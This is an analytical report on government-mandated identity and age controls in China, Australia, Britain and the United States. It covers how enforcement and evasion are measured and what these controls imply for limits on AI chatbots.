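# State-mandated identity and usage controls, and what they show about enforcing limits on AI

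## What identity and usage controls are, and how to tell whether they work

Identity and usage controls are rules and technical systems that restrict what people may do with a digital service. An identity control makes access depend on who the user is or on an attribute such as age or nationality. A usage control limits when, for how long or for what purpose a person may use the service. Many laws combine the two. China allows people under 18 to play online games only during set hours, and since December 2025 Australia has required large social media platforms to keep children under 16 from holding accounts. The Chinese government has also begun to apply these controls to AI chatbots.

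A state can order such a limit by statute, but the system that stops a fourteen-year-old from opening an app at midnight is usually inside a private company.

### The enforcement chain

Between the order and the user there are seven steps:

1. A legislature or regulator makes a rule that names the people and services it covers.
2. The service, or a contractor working for it, identifies the user. It may establish a full legal identity or a single attribute, such as being over 18.
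3. The service ties the account to that person, so that the result still holds at the next login.
4. The service puts the person in a class, such as minor or adult.
5. The service applies the limit that goes with the class. It refuses the account, hides some material or ends the session.
6. The service or the regulator looks for evasion, meaning ways past the control on the service that applies it, for example with another person's identity.
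7. A regulator or court penalizes someone, usually the company.

Only the limit itself restricts what a person can do. The steps before it determine who is limited, and checks for evasion and the threat of a penalty give companies a reason to take those steps seriously. Later steps don't catch an early mistake, so a service that mistakes a child for an adult will go on to apply the adult rules exactly as written.

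In China, the state does much of the work of identifying users before they reach any particular game. Real-name registration ties each online account to a verified legal identity, which includes a date of birth, so the registered person's age is known. The game company then enforces the time limits. Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming*, describe how the 2019 rules made each company responsible for monitoring its own under-age players and cutting them off. The weak point is the link between the account and the person using it. A child who plays on a grandparent's account is using a genuine, verified identity that belongs to someone else.

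Western systems start without that link. For years most services accepted a declared age that nobody checked. Newer laws demand age assurance, meaning any method of establishing a user's age or age band, and they generally require one fact about the user and no name. Under Britain's Online Safety Act 2023, pornography sites must determine whether a visitor is an adult. Most of the services that Ofcom, the British regulator, examined for its *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) do not routinely repeat the check, typically because they store the yes-or-no result with the account. Some social media platforms infer age from the user's activity, which they can do only after the child has signed up and used the service for some time, according to Ofcom's *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* (2026). Australia applies its limit to the account. Platforms must take "reasonable steps" to keep under-16s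 from having one, while children and parents face no penalty, as *Early days, early insights* (2026), from the country's online safety regulator, eSafety, notes. To punish a platform, the regulator must prove that it failed to take such steps, and showing that some children still have accounts is not enough, according to eSafety's *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues*.

### Limits on people and limits on AI systems

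The controls described so far restrict a person's use. A behavioral limit restricts what an AI system itself says or does, either for everyone or for a class of users. China's draft regulation on human-like chatbots, published in December 2025, contains behavioral limits of both kinds. Singer and Sheehan (2026) list its requirements in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*. Chatbots would have to remind every user to take a break after two hours, which requires no identity check. Providers would also have to switch to a "minor mode" when they suspect that a user is a child. This second rule depends on the chain, because the system has to behave differently for one class of users.

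An identity check enforces a behavioral limit only if the chatbot behaves differently depending on the result. Suppose a company verifies every user's age perfectly but then gives a 13-year-old and a 40-year-old the same model with the same instructions. The age check works, but it has no effect on what the chatbot says to either of them. Anyone auditing such a rule therefore has to test the chatbot's answers as well as the age check.

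Laws that impose similar duties can also be enforced differently. Like the Chinese rules, California's chatbot law requires break reminders, in its case after three hours, but it lets users sue for damages. Singer and Sheehan expect the Chinese rules to depend mainly on supervision by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator.

### A simple measure of effect

For limits on people, a rough formula shows how much a control achieves. The share of the target group's use that the control constrains is:

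**effect = coverage × correct identification × (1 − evasion)**

Coverage is the share of the group's use that takes place on services applying the control. Correct identification is the share of that covered use that the service assigns to the right class when the user doesn't try to deceive it. Evasion is the share of use that the control would have caught if the user had not got around it, for example with a borrowed identity or a VPN (virtual private network, software that can make a user appear to be in another country). The base should be the use that would have occurred without the rule. Otherwise the calculation leaves out children who stop using the service altogether, who are the rule's clearest success.

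Take some illustrative numbers. Services that apply the control account for 70% of the group's use, they identify 90% of that use correctly, and 40% of what they would have caught gets past them:

0.7 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.378

The rule constrains about 38% of the use it aims at, even though every service involved could truthfully advertise a check that is right 90% of the time. Perfect identification would raise that share only to 42%, while halving evasion would raise it to 50.4%. As long as coverage stays at 70%, no improvement to the check can raise the share above 70%.

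The three factors can affect one another. Suppose the regulator requires an identity document instead of a selfie. Correct identification rises to 0.98, but more teenagers borrow a parent's document, so evasion climbs to 0.5, and others leave for sites that ask for nothing, so coverage falls to 0.6. The product is 0.294, so the control is weaker even though the check is more accurate. Movement to services that do not apply the control is called displacement. Zendle and colleagues treat preventing it as one of two conditions for effective online regulation; the other is that age checks must be hard to evade. A stricter check does not always weaken the control. For example, testing that the face in front of the camera is live, and not a photograph, makes one common trick harder and may drive few people away. Regulators need to measure the side effects rather than assume they are zero.

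Coverage is easy to overstate because services are easier to count than use. Ofcom found that 64 of the 100 most popular pornography sites in Britain had age checks in June 2026. But those 100 sites receive only a little over a fifth of British visitors to adult sites, and smaller sites were much less likely to check ages. Ofcom therefore concluded that age assurance works at individual services when they deploy it correctly, "but not yet at an overall system level".

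Ofcom's guidance distinguishes technical accuracy, which is performance in the laboratory, from robustness, which is performance in actual deployment. A vendor's test result can show how well a check identifies people, but it gives little evidence of how well the check resists evasion. Most of the services Ofcom examined had taken some precautions against obvious tricks, but fewer could produce systematic tests of how their checks performed in real conditions.

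The formula treats every hour of use alike and ignores adults whom a check wrongly turns away. For a behavioral limit, it also needs a factor for the share of cases in which the system changes its behavior once it has the user's class. If a chatbot's minor mode held in 80% of the relevant conversations, the 0.378 above would fall to about 0.30. Open-weight models fall outside coverage because anyone with the hardware can run their published parameters without an account.

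### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

To show that a control works, a government can point to removed accounts, lower use of one service, a fall in a person's total use, or less harm. Evidence for one of these results is weak evidence for the next.

Removed accounts are the easiest result to count because the platforms can supply the number. eSafety's *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia* gives the first Australian tally, for the first half of December 2025, and eSafety (2026) reported more than 310,000 further accounts by early March. These totals don't show how many children were left without an account, because one child may have several, keep one that the platform missed, or open another. eSafety also surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 before the rule and again about three months after it began. The share with an account on at least one restricted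 platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, but the share who had used such a platform in the previous four weeks fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%. Of every 100 children, 13 had an account before the rule and none afterwards, and 10 of those 13 were still using a restricted platform without one.

Use of one service can fall while a person's total use stays the same. In the same survey, fewer children used Snapchat and more used Pinterest, which was not on the regulator's list of restricted platforms, but children reported using social media as often as before. eSafety could not tell whether Pinterest's growth was displacement or ordinary fluctuation. In either case, measuring only Snapchat use would have made the restrictions look successful.

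A control can reduce use without reducing harm. A rule that cuts gaming time improves children's health only if gaming time was damaging it, and researchers dispute whether it does. Zendle and colleagues review work suggesting that total playtime explains little of the variation in wellbeing. Harm could also fall with no change in use if a platform stopped showing children dangerous material, which is the aim of much of the British law. Ofcom found that the proportion of children who encountered any harmful content online did not change in the law's first months.

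### Three kinds of evidence

Most figures about these controls come from self-reports, usage logs or passive device tracking, and each can mislead in its own way.

Self-reports are survey answers, and people remember their own screen time badly. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) pooled 66 comparisons of reported and logged use and found a correlation of 0.38, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, so reported use accounts for about 14% of the variation in logged use. The average report came within 5% of the logged average in only 3 of 49 comparisons. Over-reporting was as common as under-reporting, so no simple adjustment will correct the errors. Respondents also have a reason to hide an activity when a rule forbids it. Ofcom gives this warning about its own finding that 5% of children aged 11 to 17 had recently used a VPN to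 reach content or features meant for older users.

Usage logs are records that a service or its software supplier keeps automatically. They do not depend on memory, but they count accounts rather than people. The logs that Zendle and colleagues analyzed contained about 2.5 billion distinct gamer profiles over 22 weeks, well above the population of China. They also covered players of all ages, which dilutes any effect on minors. If minors held a tenth of the accounts and played heavily as often as adults, halving their heavy play would lower the overall rate of heavy play by only a twentieth. A company's own log, sorted by registered age, can instead overstate the effect, because when a child moves to a parent's account, the recorded playtime of minors falls just as it would if the child had stopped playing.

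These differences help explain how studies of the Chinese gaming limits can reach different results without refuting each other. Zendle and colleagues, who studied accounts of every age in one segment of the industry, found no reduction in heavy play. *High compliance and reduced online gaming time among Chinese adolescents* (Zhou, Liao and colleagues, 2025) reports 93.6% compliance with the stricter limits of 2021, based on a survey of 2,715 young people. Their average age was about 11, and the figure depends on what they were willing to say about a rule that bound them.

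Passive device tracking uses software on a participant's own phone or computer to record which apps and sites that person opens. It follows a person across services, which a single company's log cannot do, but it misses activity on other devices. *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared three weeks of phone tracking with American adolescents' own reports. For social media, which the adolescents used almost entirely on phones, the averages nearly matched, at 1.64 hours a day tracked and 1.63 reported. For games, the tracker recorded 0.52 hours a day and the adolescents reported 2.48, with almost no correlation between the two. Bad memory alone cannot explain that gap, because the adolescents said only about a third of their gaming took place on phones. Apple blocked such software at the time, and of the 1,483 adolescents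 who agreed to install the tracker, only 495, all Android users, provided usable records.

Tracking data also needs careful reading when the control changes what a visit means. Ofcom's *Children’s Passive Online Measurement Pornography services* (2026) followed 701 children aged 8 to 14 and counted a visit whenever a site stayed open for at least one second, even if the child saw only a request for proof of age. Almost two-thirds of the visits lasted under ten seconds. On iPhones, turning on a personal VPN disabled the tracker, so the study was most likely to miss the children who were evading the checks. Participants may also behave differently because they know they are being watched. In a small group, one child can skew the average. One child accounted for more than half of all the time spent on these sites, and including that child raises the average from 26 minutes a month to 68.

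Even an accurate measurement of a change does not show what caused it. eSafety compared the same children before and after a nationwide rule took effect, so a change of season or a new fashion in apps could also have affected the figures. Ofcom states that it did not design its research to establish cause and effect. Zendle and colleagues compared the change in China with changes in other countries over the same weeks, which gives some idea of what would have happened without the Chinese rule.

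## Ages that users declare for themselves

For most of the web's history, a service that wanted to know a user's age simply asked. The user ticks a box or enters a birth date, and the software opens the account only if the answer meets the age threshold.

A tick box records only that the user claims to be old enough. With a birth date, the service can update the user's age over time, but if the date is false, the age stays wrong by the same amount. A ten-year-old who claims to be 13 to open an account will, without lying again, count as 18 at the age of 15.

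By the formula for a control's effect, a self-declared age gate is unusual because it classifies nearly every honest user correctly and its weakness is almost entirely evasion. A user can evade it by entering one false date of birth.

Companies had reason to prefer self-declared ages, because a question on a sign-up form costs almost nothing and collects far less about the user than a passport scan or a photograph would. American privacy law gave them another reason.

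### What a company is supposed to know

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) governs the collection of personal information from children under 13 in the United States. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the act and issued the detailed rule in 2000. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), the rule covers services directed to children under 13 and services whose operators have "actual knowledge" that they are collecting personal information from such children. Operators of either kind of service must notify parents and obtain their consent.

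The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025), the first major revision since 2013, left this test in place. Davis Polk, another law firm, describes the same two groups when explaining the requirements that took effect on April 22, 2026.

A general-audience service's duties under COPPA therefore depend largely on what its operator knows. If the operator of a photo-sharing app not aimed at children never asks for an age, and nothing else reveals one, it has no actual knowledge that a particular user is 11. If it asks and the child truthfully enters 11, it must either involve a parent or turn the child away. If the child enters 25, the company records an adult user, and its duties under COPPA do not begin unless it learns the child's real age some other way. Companies therefore had little reason to find out whether children had lied, since a lie left them with fewer obligations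 than the truth. This does not prove that any company wanted children to lie.

The rule also gives declared age a formal role. A service directed to children must normally treat every user as a child. The 2025 amendments more clearly define "mixed audience" services, a subcategory of child-directed services. According to Reed Smith, these services may limit parental consent requests to users who say they are under 13, provided that they determine age by a neutral method. A user's unverified answer therefore decides which legal rules apply to that user on these services.

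### How British children treat age checks

Britain's Online Safety Act has required stronger checks against the most harmful content since July 2025. *Children’s circumvention behaviours online* (2026), a BMG Research survey that the British government commissioned to learn how children were responding, covered 2,299 children aged 11 to 17 in the second half of May 2026. Of these, 2,029 formed a nationally representative sample. BMG added the other 270, all recent VPN users, to study them in more detail, then weighted them back to their true share of the population.

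Most children had been asked to declare their age, with 57% having ticked a box and 56% having entered a birth date. Only 45% had met any stronger method, such as a facial age estimate (26%), an upload of a government identity document (17%) or a payment-card check (17%). About a fifth had never met an age check at all. The children could generally tell which methods were stronger. Among those who had met each method, 86% thought uploading an identity document was effective at stopping people their age, 50% thought the same of entering a birth date, and a majority thought ticking a box did not work.

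The main results on evasion use several different bases, which are easy to mix up:

| What children reported | Share | Share of whom |
|---|---|---|
| Chose a service to avoid or get around a check | 53% | All children |
| Got around at least one check | 39% | All children |
| Tried to get around a check and failed | 14% | All children |
| Pretended to be someone else | 63% | Those who got around a check |
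| Used settings or tools to appear to be in another country | 27% | Those who got around a check |
| Gave a false birth date | 45% | Those who pretended to be someone else |
| Used a parent's or relative's identity details | 11% | Those who pretended to be someone else |
| Used altered images or a disguise | 6% | Those who pretended to be someone else |
| Used another person's identity details | 5% | Those who pretended to be someone else |

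Of all the children, 24% had got past a check by pretending to be someone else and 10% by changing their apparent location. Children aged 13 and over were more likely to have got past a check (43%) than those aged 11 and 12 (28%). Of those who had pretended to be someone else, 71% said it was easy.

BMG Research concludes that most of the reported evasion concerned declared age. The evidence is indirect, because it shows which checks children had encountered rather than which ones they had got around. Of the children who had got around a check, 73% had encountered a tick box and 71% a birth-date field, but 60% had also encountered at least one stronger check. The conclusion is still probably right, since borrowed identities and disguises together account for at most 22% of those who pretended to be someone else, about half the share who gave a false birth date. Location tools are the main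 exception, because a child has little reason to fake a country when a check only requires ticking a box.

Age checks surely displaced some of the 53% who chose a service to avoid one, but that figure may overstate the displacement. It includes the 37% of all children who had picked a service because it had no age check and the 34% who had picked one because its check would be easy to pass. When BMG asked the children who had picked a service with no check what they had been looking for, 52% named online games and 32% named online shopping. BMG warns that some children may have been thinking of sites that never needed an age gate.

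BMG asked only the children who had got around a check what might deter them in future. They most often chose checks that are harder to beat (44%), the risk of a permanent account ban (40%) and a notice to their parents (39%). A further two answers, a better understanding of the risks and worry about trouble with parents, drew 36% each, and 12% said that nothing would deter them. These answers are children's predictions about their own behaviour, which are weaker evidence than records of what they did when a service changed its rules.

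The survey relies entirely on self-reports, which could be wrong in either direction. In most cases a parent began the questionnaire and then handed the device to the child, which may have made children less willing to admit getting around checks. Many children declined to describe their methods when BMG invited them to. Another 4% of children said they had used location tools to pass a check after not reporting any VPN use earlier in the survey. BMG suggests that a reminder about confidentiality may have made the difference. Parents knew less than their children reported, with 25% saying their child had got around a check, compared with 39% of children who said they had.

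Another limit is that the main question was whether a child had *ever* got around a check. The 39% would include both a 17-year-old who gave a game a false birth date at age ten and one who beat a face scan last week. It is therefore not a failure rate for British age checks, and it can't show whether the 2025 duties made evasion more or less common.

The same survey gives some reason to think that declared age is still useful. Of all the children, 43% said they had never tried to get around a check. Some of them had never encountered a check or had not wanted anything behind one, so the figure does not measure how many children the checks stopped. Still, a service can use an honest answer to switch on a private profile or a content filter at almost no cost, and those defaults can help children who tell the truth even if others lie.

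How much an age check could protect children also depends on the content behind it. Among children who had got around a check and had recently seen explicit sexual content, 35% had seen it only after getting around one. The figure for hateful content was 13%, because most children who saw it had also come across it elsewhere.

### Minimum ages for chatbots

Chatbot companies adopted the same arrangement. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* set a minimum age of 13, or the age the user's country requires, and users under 18 need permission from a parent or guardian. Users must also give accurate information when they register, so a child who enters a false birth date breaks the terms. Anthropic requires users of its Claude chatbot to be at least 18, or older where local law requires it.

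A 15-year-old with a parent's permission may therefore use ChatGPT but not Claude. But Claude's higher limit has depended on the user's word at sign-up, when Anthropic asks new users to confirm their age, SQ Magazine reports. A policy change in June 2026 allows Anthropic to require age verification from existing users who show signs of being under 18. The age limit in Anthropic's consumer terms does not cover developers who use its API to build products on its models. Separate commercial terms govern that access, and a teenager using an app built on Claude may never see the consumer terms.

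### Ages declared once, for every app

Several American states have begun to move the age question from individual services to the device or app store. Someone enters the user's age once, and the system passes an age band to each app that requests it. The laws differ on whether anyone must check that age.

California's Digital Age Assurance Act, which the legislature passed in 2025 as AB 1043 and amended in September 2026, relies on declaration. The amended text, as published by CalMatters (2026), works in this order from January 1, 2027:

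1. When an adult sets up a device, the operating system must ask for the age or birth date of its primary user. For a child's device, a parent or guardian gives the answer.
2. The operating system converts the answer into one of four bands: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over.
3. A developer must request the band when a user downloads and launches its app, and the operating system or app store sends the band without a name or birth date.
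4. The law then treats the developer as having actual knowledge of the user's age range, even if the developer ignores the signal.

The last step matters most, because it removes the advantage of not asking users their age. A developer that receives "under 13" can't later claim it didn't know the user's age range. It must treat the signal as the main indicator of age unless it has clear and convincing information to the contrary, such as a different age a parent entered in the app's own settings.

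The law does not require proof of the declared age at any step. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, considers the law unconstitutional but accepts that it does not require age verification. Companies that make a good-faith effort to comply are not liable for a wrong age signal. The state attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one.

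The law also has gaps in coverage. It exempts distributors of operating systems whose licenses let anyone copy, modify and redistribute them, including many versions of Linux. Legislators dropped a proposal to send the age signal to browsers and websites. The duty to request an age band begins when a user downloads an app, so a chatbot that a child uses only through a browser would not receive one.

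Texas goes further with its App Store Accountability Act, which requires app stores to verify each user's age by a "commercially reasonable" method. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit cited that standard in *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Ken Paxton* (2026) when it described the burden on companies as minimal. Stores must link a minor's account to a parent's, and the parent must approve downloads and purchases. For new accounts in the state, Apple has adults confirm that they are 18 or older, requires minors to join a family group, and always shares the user's age range with developers. Parents can't turn off the approval requirement.

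The Texas law is in force while a challenge to it continues. A federal judge blocked it in December 2025, according to *Litigation to Protect Free Speech and Interstate Commerce*, a chronology by CCIA, the technology trade group that brought one of the two lawsuits. The Fifth Circuit suspended that block on June 4, 2026, and the Supreme Court declined to intervene in July, ABC News reported in *Supreme Court won't block state from enforcing age verification law* (2026). The appeal had reached oral argument by early August, according to Sellers's *A court is weighing whether Texas can require age checks* (2026).

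Utah's version falls between the other two. The Utah Legislature's *Utah App Store Accountability Act Amendments* (2026) requires app stores to verify a user's age category by commercially available methods, but for a minor those methods must include a parent's statement of the child's age, so part of the verification is still a declaration, made by an adult. If the store's information and the app's indicate different ages, the developer must base its initial safety settings on the lower one, so a child can't loosen those settings by claiming to be older inside the app.

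The main duties under Utah's App Store Act begin on May 6, 2027. McDermott's *Effort to invalidate original Utah App Store Act voluntarily dismissed* reports that CCIA dropped its lawsuit after the legislature postponed them. Enforcement will depend on lawsuits by harmed minors and their parents, who can recover at least $1,000 per violation. But they can sue only over the act's prohibitions, such as the ban on holding a minor to terms of service without parental consent, so they have no direct claim against a store merely for failing to verify an age.

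All three laws give parents an age setting that applies to many apps, and parents of younger children seem likely to use it. In the British survey, only 2% of parents of 11- and 12-year-olds said they did not try to limit what their children did online, compared with 22% of parents of 16- and 17-year-olds. The shared setting saves parents from having to find the age setting in every app, but if they enter the wrong age, every app that relies on the setting receives it. In California, the signal is based on the age of the device's primary user, so apps would treat a ten-year-old who borrows a parent's phone as an adult.

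## How China ties online accounts to legal identities

China's real-name registration is based on the 18-character resident identity number that every citizen has and the police already keep on record. Since 2010, the government has required phone companies, online platforms and game companies to link their customers to these numbers. The requirements differ considerably in what users must do and what the company learns about them.

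| Layer and date | What the user submits | Who checks it, and how | What comes back | What stays on file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident identity number, present form since 1999 | Household registration details | Local police, against population records | A number and an identity card | The police record |
| SIM card, registration since 2010, face scans since December 2019 | Identity card and live face | The carrier, against the card | A working phone number | Identity details, until two years after service ends |
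| Platform account, Cybersecurity Law since June 2017 | Usually a phone number and a texted code, sometimes a name and identity number | The platform, directly or through a vendor | A match or a mismatch | The phone number and any identity details the user gave |
| Game account, state system since 2021 | Name and identity number | The game company, through the state system | Success, pending or failure; on success, a personal code | The code, with log-on and log-off times |
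| Network identity, since July 2025 | Identity document and live face | A state platform, against identity records | For the company, usually just the result | Identity data, on the state platform |

### The identity number and the SIM card

The identity number is useful for age checks because it contains the holder's birth date. Six digits give the place where the holder was registered, eight give the date of birth, and three form a serial number that is odd for men and even for women. Software calculates the last character from the other 17 to catch typing errors, but anyone can do the same calculation and produce a well-formed number for a person who does not exist. A service therefore has to check a database to confirm that a number is genuine. The built-in details are also a privacy problem because a leaked number reveals the holder's birth date, sex and place of registration, as Qingdao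 Morning Post (2025) pointed out.

Carriers began registering buyers of new SIM cards in September 2010, and a September 2013 ministry rule extended the duty to phone customers generally. Since December 2019, carriers' shops have also had to compare the buyer's face with the identity card, which makes it harder to register a phone with someone else's identity card.

Any website can then rely on the carrier's work by texting a code to the number, though this shows only that the user has the phone. A company that also wants to confirm the subscriber's name can pay for a three-way check. The data vendor juhe.cn describes one in its *三网手机实名制认证开发文档*. The company submits a name, an identity number and a phone number and learns whether they match. Tianyi Cloud, the cloud business of the carrier China Telecom, sells a check that compares a name, an identity number and a photograph of the face with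 an "authoritative" database. Both services confirm details that the company has already collected, so they don't reduce the number of companies that handle this information.

### What the law asks of platforms

The Cybersecurity Law made real names a general duty in June 2017. Companies that provide internet access, phone service, instant messaging or a place to publish information must obtain users' real identity information and refuse anyone who won't give it. (South Korea had imposed a narrower duty on large websites until its Constitutional Court struck it down in 2012.)

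China's rules on account information, which took effect in August 2022, let a platform meet the real-name requirement by verifying a person's mobile number or identity document number, or an organization's registration code. A platform that verifies an identity document number learns the user's age. If it relies on a phone number instead, police can trace the account to a subscriber, but the platform may know neither the subscriber's name nor birth date.

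### One new game account

Game companies need to know players' ages, so they face a stricter check. In September 2018 Tencent, the largest of them, was preparing to check new players of its game Honour of Kings against police data for the first time, according to South China Morning Post's *Tencent launches strictest verification system yet to detect minors*. Two years later the government was about to launch its own system nationwide, according to Borak's *China’s real name verification system for games to launch nationwide by September*. The system's operating manual, *网络游戏防沉迷实名认证系统用户操作手册* (2021), comes from the information center of the Communist Party's central propaganda department. The National Press and Publication Administration, which licenses games, approves the companies and games that connect to the system.

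Suppose a player opens an account in a new mobile game. The manual and an official set of answers to companies' questions, *网络游戏防沉迷实名认证系统用户手册*, describe most of what follows:

1. The player types in a name and an identity number.
2. The game company sends both to the state system, together with its own label for this attempt.
3. The system looks for a matching record and answers with success, pending or failure. On success it adds a code that stands for that person.
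4. The company can read the birth date in the identity number, which puts the player in the class of minors or of adults.
5. The company applies the limits for that class, and reports to the state system when the player logs on and off.

Most identity checks return an answer immediately, but a few take up to 48 hours because the system keeps some of its records in slower storage. During the wait, the player is allowed to register, log in and spend money, and the company is allowed to leave the limits off. If the system breaks down, everyone is allowed to keep playing. Officials evidently preferred to let a few children through for a day or two rather than lock out adults.

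The personal code is the most consequential part of the design. According to the information center, each person has a single code that every company receives and uses in its reports, and nobody can delete or reset it. Companies must report when adults play as well as minors, so the state has a record of both, and they should normally send the times within three minutes. Unregistered guests appear under a device identifier. When companies asked what the data was for, officials cited the revised law on the protection of minors.

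The central system verifies names and collects session times, but the companies have to enforce the limits and end sessions themselves. A company can fail to do this even when every account is correctly classified. On the evening of April 18, 2023, inspectors found that accounts registered to minors could still be used to play and pay in three games on one company's app after 10 p.m., when the law forbids it, according to the Xiamen cultural market enforcement unit's *厦门某网络公司在每日二十二时至次日八时向未成年人提供网络游戏服务案*.

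When the system began, the online check did not cover players from Hong Kong, Macau, Taiwan and abroad. They had to send the game company a photograph of their identity document and another of themselves holding it, and the company kept both. They gave a private company more personal information than mainland players did, yet the check was presumably weaker because it relied on the company's own inspection of the photographs.

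### One new chatbot account

A Chinese chatbot account usually requires much less identifying information. DeepSeek and Doubao, two of the most popular, let a mainland user register with a mobile number and a texted code, without submitting a name, identity number or birth date.

China's regulation on "deep synthesis", the official term for AI-generated text, images, audio and video, took effect in January 2023. Under it, providers may authenticate users by mobile number, identity number or the national network identity, and may not offer publishing functions to anyone they have not authenticated. In April 2023, the first draft of separate rules on generative AI expressly required real identity information. The final version, three months later, left that clause out, though the general duties remained.

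An online account is tied to the legal identity of whoever registered the SIM card. If a father bought the card for his 12-year-old daughter, the account is traced to him. Police can find the family, but the chatbot company can't tell from the sign-up that the user is a child. The company could ask for a name and identity number and pay for a check that both match the phone number, but the daughter would pass it by entering her father's details.

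The game verification system does not fill this gap, because it covers only licensed online games. The government's December 2025 draft rules on human-like chatbots, available in English in Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, would require the minor mode that Singer and Sheehan described. Providers would turn it on when they suspect that a user is a child. They would not need to rely on suspicion if registration had already established the user's age.

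China had 602 million generative AI users in December 2025, more than half of its 1.125 billion internet users, according to Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026).

### A network number issued by the state

On July 15, 2025, the government formally introduced a way for people to prove their identity without giving each company their identity number. The launch followed a year-long pilot, according to The Paypers in *China launches cyber ID system despite privacy concerns*. The Ministry of Public Security's *国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法* (2025), a regulation that six departments issued together, defines a network number and a network certificate. The network number is a string of letters and digits that corresponds to one person and shows none of that person's details. The network certificate is a digital credential that carries the number and further identity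 information in unreadable form. English-language state media call them an "internet code" and an "internet certificate", as in Wang's *New measure to ensure online safety* (2025).

To get them, a person installs the state's app and applies with an identity document. Tsinghua University's *实名认证功能使用说明*, a guide for holders of its accounts, explains that the phone must have the short-range chip used for contactless payment. The applicant can use a relative's phone, since the application happens only once. To link a university account, the user scans a code on the screen and then completes a face check by blinking, turning their head and opening their mouth. After that, the user can log in by scanning a code with the app.

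If the law requires the company to verify users but not to keep their identity documents, the state platform should return only the result. If the law requires the company to keep identity details, the platform supplies the minimum, with the user's consent. The platform may also send an age marker for minors and older people. A chatbot company could then learn that a user is under 18 without learning the user's name or birthday, which is close to what Western age-assurance laws require. A parent must apply on behalf of a child under 14, and must also consent when the child uses the number to register somewhere.

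The scheme is legally voluntary for both individuals and platforms. A platform that connects to it must give the same service to users who prove their identity another way. Government departments must also keep other methods available.

Take-up is still small for a country of China's size. Legal Daily's *全国已有4000万人申领国家网络身份证* (2026), citing ministry figures, reported that by July 2026, 40 million people had obtained a network identity and the platform had carried out 280 million checks. That is about 3.6% of internet users and an average of seven checks per holder. More than 530 apps, mini-programs and websites accept the identity, including WeChat, Taobao and Douyin. People had downloaded the app 90 million times, so many of them apparently did not go on to obtain an identity, although some downloads must be repeats.

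The scheme's use may become harder to keep voluntary as officials find more uses for it. Twenty-five laws, regulations or policy documents contained a clause on it by July 2026, and eight from the previous year mentioned it or encouraged its use ahead of other methods, according to the ministry text in Hangzhou Net's *筑牢数字屏障守护公民个人身份信息安全* (2026). Officials are also connecting the registration systems for the civil service examination and other public examinations. Candidates who may legally use another method could still find only the state app convenient. Eleven agencies, including the central bank, the customs service and the tax administration, changed the wider framework in November 2026 by issuing rules on mutual recognition of "distributed" digital identities, as People's Daily Online reported in *国家网信办等十一部门联合公布《分布式数字身份互通互认应用规定》* (2026).

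### Privacy from companies, visibility to the state

Officials argue that the scheme reduces the personal data companies hold. Under the older checks, a shop, a travel agency and a game company can each store the same name and identity number, and any of them may leak it. With the network identity, they receive the result of the check but not the number. Legal Daily gives the example of airline tickets. Fraudsters use leaked personal details in scams about refunds and changed bookings, and passengers on airlines in the pilot can now book without typing in their identity details.

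The benefit is real but limited. A platform may still ask for identity details if another law provides for it or the user agrees, and a user who wants the service may well agree. The platform also keeps its other data on the user, such as a delivery address and everything the user does there. The ministry's figures count checks, so they don't show whether any company now holds less identity data than it did in 2025.

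Critics are concerned about the information the state holds. CHRD and ARTICLE 19 warned in *China’s Draft Internet ID Measure Threatens to Tighten Online Censorship* (2025) that the draft regulation would further restrict expression and hinder the work of human rights defenders. In 2024, Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua, had compared the plan to fitting a monitor to each person's online activity. Lemos (2025) reported in *China Introduces National Cyber ID Amid Privacy Concerns* that privacy and digital rights activists were still objecting to greater government control when the scheme began.

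Critics worry because every check passes through one state platform, which could record which services a person uses and when. Zheng Fang, an AI professor at Tsinghua who supports the scheme, says in Yangcheng Evening News's *什么是网号、网证？* (2026) that shopping sites may not record the information and that it sits on the state's platform. He offers this as reassurance, but critics object to the state's platform holding the information.

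How much the state gains is harder to judge. It could already find the person behind most accounts, because phone numbers are linked to identity cards and the Cybersecurity Law obliges companies to assist the police. But an investigator generally had to begin with an account and ask the company who owned it. A central log would let the investigator begin with a person and find their accounts. The "one view" that critics fear would show those accounts and their login times, but not messages or posts. That could still expose a dissident who posts under a pseudonym on a small forum.

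Under the regulation, the state platform may collect only the data that authentication needs, may not use it for other purposes without separate consent, and must delete it when the law or the user requires. But the limit on other uses doesn't apply where another law or administrative regulation provides otherwise, and the platform need not inform people where the law requires secrecy. The police and the internet regulator are responsible for the scheme and also punish violations of it, and nobody outside the government can check whether the platform keeps a log.

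The scheme probably does protect people from careless companies, as officials say, but critics are right that it asks people to trust the state with more of their data. At seven checks per person, the directory would still hold little about each one. The game system better shows what could follow, because it already assigns a permanent code, is compulsory and records when adults log in. If the network identity became compulsory in practice, the critics' objection would outweigh the gain in privacy from companies.

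### Who opened the account, and who is using it

Chinese officials describe the main weakness of all these layers with a phrase that translates roughly as "real name, but not the real person". Legal Daily uses the phrase in describing how WeChat, Youku and other services have adopted the network identity for account security.

Registration checks a person's identity only once. The carrier scans the buyer's face when it sells the SIM card, but a child may then use the phone for years. The basic game check is weaker still, because it only compares a name with an ID number. Both are printed on every identity card, so the check can't show who entered them. If a boy copies the details from his grandfather's card, the check returns "success" because the name and number match. The company then calculates an age of 68 and treats the account as an adult's from then on.

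A face scan makes this harder, but it only checks who is in front of the camera at that moment. *Effect of online game policy on smartphone game play time* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) lists relatives' faces, parents' identity cards, and borrowed or purchased accounts among the ways Chinese children get past the game controls.

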